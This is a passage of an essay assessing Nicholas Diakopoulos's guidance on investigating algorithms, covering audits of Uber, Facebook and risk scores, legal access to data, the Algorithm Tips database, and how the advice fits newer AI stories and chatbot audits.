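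This worked better for finding leads than for measurement. Using the tool, one of the journalists found a previously unknown relative among Facebook's suggestions. Volunteers also helped Gizmodo test the common suspicion that looking at someone's profile makes you appear among that person's suggestions, and Gizmodo found that a visit alone did not. But a reporter who hears only about surprising suggestions cannot tell how often the feature goes wrong.

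### Outcomes before mechanisms

Diakopoulos advises reporters to focus on what an algorithm does to people before trying to explain exactly how it works. He writes that showing a system discriminates is often more valuable as a first step than explaining how the discrimination came about. Once a reporter raises the alarm, others can investigate the cause. The Message Machine error supports this advice. ProPublica had good evidence that people received different emails, and was wrong only about the reason.

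Jonathan Stray, who teaches computational journalism at Columbia, told Columbia Journalism Review that the Uber study was "a lovely analysis" but that he had trouble interpreting it. He said that comparing race with almost any other factor will probably show some association. This is partly because location and income stand in for race, and such factors affect each other in unexpected ways. He also asked whether Uber has a responsibility to provide equal service at all.

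Stark and Diakopoulos had allowed for income, which answered part of this objection but not the part about location. Areas with many bars and universities attract more riders. If those areas are also whiter, a difference caused by demand could appear in the model as an effect of race. Stark and Diakopoulos knew this, but Uber's API did not show how many people wanted a ride, so they could not separate demand from supply. Stark requested the city's taxi records to help fill the gap. They also pointed out that long waits may drive customers away, and that some drivers admitted going offline to avoid requests from certain areas. In the chapter, Diakopoulos therefore says that it is difficult to blame Uber's algorithm directly, and attributes the disparity to the whole system, including its drivers.

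In the same article, ProPublica's Larson defended such stories more generally. He was discussing his finding that The Princeton Review was almost twice as likely to quote Asian families the highest of three prices for a tutoring course. ProPublica did not suggest that the company had used ethnicity to set the price. "Not all stories have a bad guy," Larson said. For him, the important story is that a group suffers harm, whatever anyone's motive.

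He is right that a long wait is a burden whatever the reason. But his defence concerns Uber's motives, and Stray's objection is about what caused the gap. Even a reporter who says nothing about motives can mislead readers by implying that the software produced the gap. The cause also affects which remedy would work. Stark wanted to find out whether residents without bank accounts were unable to use Uber, and if they were, changing the surge formula would not help them.

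Diakopoulos's advice is therefore sound if reporters describe the outcome narrowly and say which explanations remain open. He also assumes that somebody else can take the investigation further. In this case Uber held the records of who opened the app and when drivers logged off, so an outsider alerted by the story could do little more than the reporters had.

### Getting access to the evidence

The chapter describes several obstacles to investigating an algorithm. Reporters may not know where to start or what to ask for, and Diakopoulos offers his database, Algorithm Tips, to help them begin. They may disagree about what to expect, since fairness in a criminal risk score differs from fairness in the price of an airline seat. The system may also change while they are studying it. Diakopoulos writes that Google typically changes its search algorithm 500 to 600 times a year, and Meta's *Facebook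 People You May Know AI system*, updated in December 2024, describes that feature's models and inputs as changing frequently. An audit is therefore evidence about a particular period, so a reporter who wants to write about the present has to repeat it.

The chapter describes American government agencies' responses to records requests about their algorithms as "uneven at best" and suggests legal reform. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had to go to court for documents about software that US customs officials use to assess the risk posed by travellers. The agency then released many pages of blacked-out screenshots, arguing that a skilled person could use the unredacted versions to hack the system. Even when an agency hands over its code, the program may be decades old and need hardware that few people still have. New York's teacher scores and Broward County's COMPAS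 scores both came from requests for outputs, which suggests that reporters should ask for outputs first.

When reporters investigate private companies, the main risk is legal. The day after Gizmodo released its tool in January 2018, Facebook objected that it broke the site's terms of service by asking users for their passwords. Gizmodo changed the tool to use Facebook's own login page, but Facebook replied that it did not allow automated data collection at all. Facebook stopped pressing Gizmodo only after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke that March. Gizmodo's reporters had worried about a lawsuit, partly because courts had sometimes read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, to cover violations of a website's terms.

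The Supreme Court narrowed that law in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. It ruled for a Georgia police sergeant who had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. The Court held that people do not violate the Act merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain, which makes it harder to argue that breaking a website's terms is a federal crime. But it left open whether contracts and policies, as well as technical barriers, can put information off limits.

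The ruling also does not require companies to tolerate audits. The Knight Institute, a free-speech law centre at Columbia University, had asked Facebook to exempt journalism and research in the public interest from its terms, and Facebook refused. In August 2021, two months after *Van Buren*, Facebook shut down the accounts of two New York University researchers who were using their own tool to study political advertising. A reporter in the United States is safer from prosecution than when Diakopoulos drafted the chapter, but can still lose an account or face a claim for breach of contract.

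The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring the largest platforms and search engines to share data. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply through national regulators for non-public data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be studying "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. A separate rule on publicly accessible data also covers researchers at non-profit bodies.

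Neither rule gives people access because they are journalists. A commercial newspaper will usually need a university partner, while a non-profit that does research, as AlgorithmWatch did, has a better claim to the public data. The Act would help with a study of Google's results or Facebook's suggestions, but it does not cover a county's risk scores. Reporters still depend on public-records law for those.

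## Have reporters been able to use the advice, and does it fit AI in 2026?

A records request works only if the reporter knows that a system exists and what the agency calls it. Officials may file a program that predicts reoffending under "risk assessment" and never use the word "algorithm". Diakopoulos and his colleagues built Algorithm Tips, an online database of algorithms in American government, to help with this. Trielli, Stark and Diakopoulos (2017) say it aims to make newsworthy leads easier to find. In the chapter, Diakopoulos recommends the database first to reporters who want to start.

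### The Algorithm Tips database

The database held more than 150 leads in 2017, according to *How to report on algorithms even if you're not a data whiz*, a CJR article by Diakopoulos and Daniel Trielli. The Tow Center's *Data & Computational Journalism* reports that the database drew almost 1,000 visitors a month early on.

In a later version, a program searched US government websites every week for 67 terms, such as "predictive analytics", and a statistical model ranked the documents it found. In tests, about 15 of the model's top 25 documents were relevant, compared with 10 or 11 in a random 25. A journalism student then read 40 documents a week, about 5 percent of the total, and summarised those that described an algorithm. Five paid online workers rated each algorithm for possible harm, reach, and how controversial or surprising it was.

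For *Towards Understanding and Supporting Journalistic Practices Using Semi-Automated News Discovery Tools* (2021), Diakopoulos, Trielli and Lee gave this version to eight professional journalists for eight weeks. The journalists found it a useful starting point, and some were surprised at how widely governments use algorithms. But several were too busy with other projects to pursue a lead. One gave up on some entries because the government documents behind them were too long to judge quickly. Another thought the database's definition of an algorithm was "too broad for a reporting perspective", since it included scorecards and flowcharts that a person could fill in by hand.

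All eight journalists were already interested in government algorithms, so the trial is weak evidence about reporters in general. Diakopoulos and colleagues also left for future research the question of whether such leads become published stories. They showed only that the database saves some effort at the start of an investigation, when most of the work is still to come.

The complaint about the definition was fair. Lee, Sinchai and colleagues (2022), in *Cataloging Algorithmic Decision Making in the U.S. Government*, classified 716 entries in the Algorithm Tips database and found that 71 percent gave no sign of involving software. Only 18 entries, or 2.5 percent, involved machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data. The database contained only what agencies had posted online, so these figures don't show how often American agencies used AI. An earlier survey cited in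 the paper found that nearly half of 142 federal agencies had used AI or machine learning tools. A reporter relying on Algorithm Tips would therefore have found many public-health flowcharts and probably missed the systems that agencies preferred not to publicise.

The newest of those entries dates from December 2021, and it is unclear whether the database still runs. It cost about $800 a month in 2021, mostly for labour, because software could not yet judge the documents well enough on its own. Language models could probably do much of that work now, so a newsroom could build a similar database for its own state or city more cheaply.

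### Questions for reporters without technical skills

In a CJR article, Trielli and Diakopoulos suggest three approaches that require no data analysis. The first is to critique what an algorithm does. For example, a federal agency uses a formula to identify places short of health professionals, and a reporter can ask which places it might overlook. The second is to find out who owns the algorithm, how the government chose the supplier and whether the supplier had an unfair advantage. The third is to show how widely the algorithm is used. The Internal Revenue Service used one program to inspect 3.5 million tax returns in 2016, so a single error could have affected many people.

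CJR concedes that a critique may carry less weight as evidence than an audit. A list of things that might go wrong with a formula is a list of questions to report on. Reporting on ownership is a stronger approach because reporters can check contracts and bids. It also goes beyond the chapter's four angles, since a city can buy an accurate program through a corrupt tender.

Trielli and Diakopoulos (2020), in *How Journalists Can Systematically Critique Algorithms*, offer a more orderly set of questions. For the input, they ask whether the system uses appropriate data and avoids data it should not use. American postcodes, for instance, can reveal race even when a program has no field for it. For the calculation, they ask whether the program does what its makers intended and what harm its false positives and false negatives cause. For the output, they ask whether the people who operate the system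 can understand and use it. Their example is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 Max, which pushed down the noses of two airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019. The pilots had no training on the software and could not tell what it was doing.

Their last question is whether the application is valid at all. China's government uses facial recognition to track the Uighur minority, and greater accuracy would make the tracking worse. The chapter can treat such a case, like Weibo's censorship, only as a breach of a norm. Asking about the design is more direct, and reporters can do it without technical knowledge.

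The same paper matches methods to how much of the system a reporter can see.

| What the reporter has | What the reporter can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The code | Look for bugs, or run the program on simulated data | DNA-testing software in New York, whose code ProPublica went to court to obtain |
| Inputs and outputs | Reverse-engineer or audit the system | Chicago's Strategic Subject List |
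| Only inputs or only outputs | Analyse them and compare them with other records | COMPAS scores in Broward County |
| Only background information | Study manuals and publicity, and interview users and people affected | Facial recognition in China |

The Strategic Subject List scored people in Chicago by how likely they were to be involved in a shooting, as an offender or a victim. The city kept the algorithm secret but published the scores of about 399,000 people, without names, along with their age, sex, race and some details of their arrests. Reporters at The Upshot, a section of The New York Times, had the outputs and many of the inputs. They used linear regression, which estimates how the score changes with one factor when the other factors stay the same. They found that younger people and people who had been victims of crime got higher scores. Gang membership had relatively little effect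 on the score, which contradicted what the police had said.

Trielli and Diakopoulos describe a way to check such a result. The reporters could set aside part of the data, estimate the formula from the rest and see how well it predicted the scores they had set aside. A close match would show that they could reproduce the scores, but it would not prove that the police used the same factors, because an unpublished factor might be correlated with a published one, as donation history was with age in the Obama emails. The finding about gangs is safer, since a factor with a large weight should have stood out in so many records.

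The regression covers only how the scores are calculated. The list is meant to include likely victims, so a high score for a crime victim is not a mistake. Whether a high score does harm depends on how police treat the people on the list, and a reporter can learn that only from officers and residents.

### Working in teams

Few reporters could do all this alone. Diakopoulos notes that teams did most of the investigations he cites, and says that members or outside collaborators can divide up the interviewing, records requests, data collection and statistics if someone leads them and they communicate clearly. WIRED and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom in the Netherlands, later examined an algorithm that the city of Rotterdam used to pick welfare recipients for fraud investigations. Andrew Couts of WIRED told Pocket that the story took dozens of people.

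Working in a team also lets reporters without technical training cover algorithms. Pablo Jiménez Arandia, a freelance reporter in Spain, writes in an article for the Exposing the Invisible project that in 2020 he "barely knew what an algorithm was". He now works mainly on this subject but still doesn't consider himself a technical expert. He usually begins with a records request and passes any reply he can't understand to a data reporter or a trusted specialist. In 2024 he was part of a team that obtained technical details of RisCanvi, a risk score for prisoners in Catalonia, and recreated how it works. Through an association of prisoners' relatives he met Jesús, a man the system had assessed, and the team built the story around him.

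Jiménez Arandia's career supports Diakopoulos's claim in *How to watchdog algorithms* that reporters without data skills can take part, but it doesn't show that a small newsroom can manage without specialists. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* warns that many of the best-known investigations took years and that some projects fail. An editor with three reporters can follow up a lead about a contract, but probably can't spare one of them for two years to investigate a risk score.

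### Who has taken up the chapter

The clearest citation is in *Acing the algorithmic beat, journalism's next frontier*, a 2019 Nieman Lab article by three Wall Street Journal employees. They call "The Algorithms Beat" a "foundational paper" and credit Diakopoulos with the angle about social values and legal norms. The handbook was printed two years later, so they must have read an earlier version.

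They also add other angles. An algorithm can be news because it creates or disrupts an industry (as with self-driving cars), because researchers have made an advance, or because governments want to regulate it. None of these angles requires a bad decision. They bring the subject closer to an ordinary technology or business beat and make it easier to fill a page every week, but they weaken the common theme that Diakopoulos could use to answer Chase Davis.

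The article also repairs a weakness in the chapter by covering "implicit errors", where a system works as programmed and still does harm. YouTube presumably designs its recommendations to keep people watching, and researchers told The Guardian that the system tends to suggest extremist videos. A reporter who looks only for malfunctions could miss that story. To find it, the reporter has to ask what the company is trying to maximise, a question on the article's checklist.

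The Nieman Lab article is weaker evidence that reporters have used the chapter. It was written by the Journal's research and development chief, a research fellow and the chief product and technology officer. It describes some of the Journal's investigations but does not say that the chapter led to any of them.

Elsewhere the chapter's influence is harder to separate from that of Diakopoulos's other work. In the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Introducing Algorithmic Literacy for Journalists*, Andy Lee Roth presents a free website of guides for reporters and quotes the Nieman Lab article but not the chapter. When he announced the project in the institute's *Big tech algorithms*, he took his definition of algorithmic accountability reporting from Diakopoulos's 2019 book, *Automating the News*. The chapter has almost the same wording, but readers of Roth's site get the idea without it. The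 institute's January 2025 reading list, *Resources to support newsrooms’ responsible use of and reporting on algorithms*, includes other work by Diakopoulos but neither the chapter nor Algorithm Tips.

The suggested citation in Roth's launch article is dated February 2024. That must be an error, because in July 2024 he was still describing what he planned to build, and the Reynolds Journalism Institute lists the article under 24 February 2025. The institute's *How the 2024–25 RJI Fellows are moving journalism forward* (2025) reports that the site had received more than 3,000 visitors by October 2025 and that teachers and newsroom trainers were adopting its guidance.

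Similar vocabulary is even weaker evidence that reporters have used the chapter's advice. Journalism.co.uk's *Why algorithmic accountability reporting needs to go beyond transparency* covers a conference talk by Jonathan Albright, then research director of the Tow Center. It says reporters should explain how algorithms prioritise, classify, associate and filter information. Diakopoulos's 2013 report for the same centre uses the same words for its four types of decision, so if the wording had a direct source, it was more likely that report than the chapter.

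No known study measures whether the chapter changed what newsrooms do. In one of the nearest studies, *Challenges and Needs in Algorithmic Literacy for Journalists*, Couraceiro, Foà and Pinto-Martinho surveyed 219 Portuguese journalists about their understanding of algorithms but did not ask which guides had influenced them.

### How well the angles fit newer stories

A more recent guide offers a way to test the chapter against current AI. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) produced it with the Pulitzer Center, which trains and funds journalists. In it, Gabriel Geiger and Lam Thuy Vo arrange stories by the stages of building AI. Developers gather data and computing power, they use these to make a model, and then somebody applies the model. Reporters can use these stages to decide where to look, and Diakopoulos's angles to work out why something they have found is news.

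Most of the guide's cases about models and applications fit Diakopoulos's angles well. El Confidencial obtained the formula for the Catalan prison score and reported that it gave some groups higher scores on discriminatory or irrelevant grounds, which fits his discrimination angle. In India, a facial recognition app for distributing food rations failed to recognise some pregnant or nursing women because their faces no longer matched old photographs. These false negatives denied people food they were due, the sort of error he considers newsworthy.

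The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism collected thousands of price quotes from Grab, a ride-hailing app, much as Stark and Diakopoulos had collected waiting times from Uber. It found that Grab always charged a surge fee that was supposed to apply only in heavy traffic. This finding belongs under broken rules. Unlike Stark and Diakopoulos, the reporters could compare the fees with a stated condition for charging them, so they didn't have to decide what fair service would look like.

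Other cases need two angles. The Guardian reported on an asylum seeker who spent six months stranded in an American detention centre while a translation app garbled his words. The app made errors, which were likely in a language with little training data. But officials also relied on it when he could not communicate with anyone, which looks like misuse. A reporter who treated this only as a software error would understate the officials' responsibility.

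Rest of World analyzed 3,000 pictures from Midjourney, an image generator, and found crude stereotypes of various cultures. The story fits most obviously under discrimination, but reporters also need a baseline, which is harder to find for pictures than for risk scores. They can check a risk score against how many people reoffended, but no record shows how a picture of a person from a particular country should look. Census figures could help with age or sex, though not with clothes or surroundings, and a set of pictures that matched the census might still be insulting. The best evidence may be how little the pictures vary, since people in a country of millions differ widely.

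### Stories that begin before the software decides anything

The chapter poorly covers the guide's other two stages, data and computing power. Many AI companies depend on poorly paid workers who label pictures or sort violent text. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found gig workers who were unknowingly helping to train facial recognition systems for the Russian government. These workers suffer harm while the software is still in development, so a reporter who waits for it to make a bad decision will miss that harm. The chapter's broad definition of an algorithm includes the people who design and maintain it, and could be extended to these workers, but none of the chapter's four angles covers them.

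Labellers can also be valuable sources. Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau told a conference in March 2026 that low-paid data workers may be more willing to talk than better-paid colleagues, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026). The chapter's list of insiders to interview includes only designers, developers and data scientists.

Copyright fits a little better. The Atlantic reported that Meta had allegedly used thousands of pirated books to train its Llama models. That could be a breach of the law, but Meta would have committed it by copying the books, even if Llama never gave a bad answer. Energy use has even less to do with decisions made by software. Laís Martins, a Pulitzer Center fellow, found that a planned TikTok data centre in Brazil was expected to use as much electricity as 2.2 million people.

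One could reply that labour and energy reporters already cover such matters, and that a beat that includes power stations has no boundary. This is Davis's objection, which is stronger for AI than it was for risk scores. Akshat Rathi of Bloomberg suggested a practical answer at the same conference. His newsroom's climate reporters work with colleagues on other desks, and he recommended that AI reporters do the same. An energy reporter can ask how much power a data centre will draw, while a colleague who knows AI checks whether the company's plans require that much.

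### Auditing a chatbot

Open-ended text complicates the method of an investigation as well as its angle. An audit works for a chatbot when a question has a definite answer, such as whether a court convicted a particular man. It works less well for a request to summarise a long report or give advice on a divorce. There may be many good answers, and a summary can mislead through what it omits even if every sentence is true. The terms "false positive" and "false negative" then have no clear meaning.

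A reporter can still write down criteria, such as whether the summary mentions the report's main finding, and have several people grade the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. The company may well dispute the criteria, just as Northpointe disputed ProPublica's definition of fairness. Publishing the criteria before collecting the answers would at least show that the reporter had not chosen them to produce a scandal.

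The answers also vary. Chris Moran of The Guardian told the conference that the paper has no public chatbot because a chatbot's responses "will always change, will always be novel", the Reuters Institute reports. One alarming answer therefore proves that a failure can happen, but not that it is common. A reporter can also miss a failure. Suppose that 2 percent of a chatbot's answers to a question contain a false accusation. If the answers are independent, a reporter who asks 100 times has a 13 percent chance of seeing no false accusations (0.98 to the power of 100). Real users will also phrase the question in ways the reporter never tried. An audit of a chatbot therefore requires many phrasings and many repetitions, even when nobody has changed the system.

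### Why government scores still matter

The kinds of systems Diakopoulos wrote the chapter for are still in use alongside chatbots. Amnesty International's toolkit, published in December 2025 and written partly for journalists, covers software that governments use to predict welfare fraud or crime and to sort visa applications. Amnesty had investigated several such systems in the previous three years. The chapter needs little updating for these systems, because they still put people into categories, and reporters can still count the mistakes and compare groups.

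Amnesty agrees with Diakopoulos that an algorithm includes the people and institutions around it, but it wants investigators to keep pressing for change after they publish, through campaigns or lawsuits if necessary. He leaves that to others, and many newspapers would refuse to campaign for fear of losing their independence. Amnesty also differs from him in judging systems by international human rights law, which binds states whatever technology they use. Reporters can use that standard without joining a campaign, and it is a firmer basis for calling a decision "bad" than their own expectations, although it does not specify how many innocent people a city may investigate for fraud.
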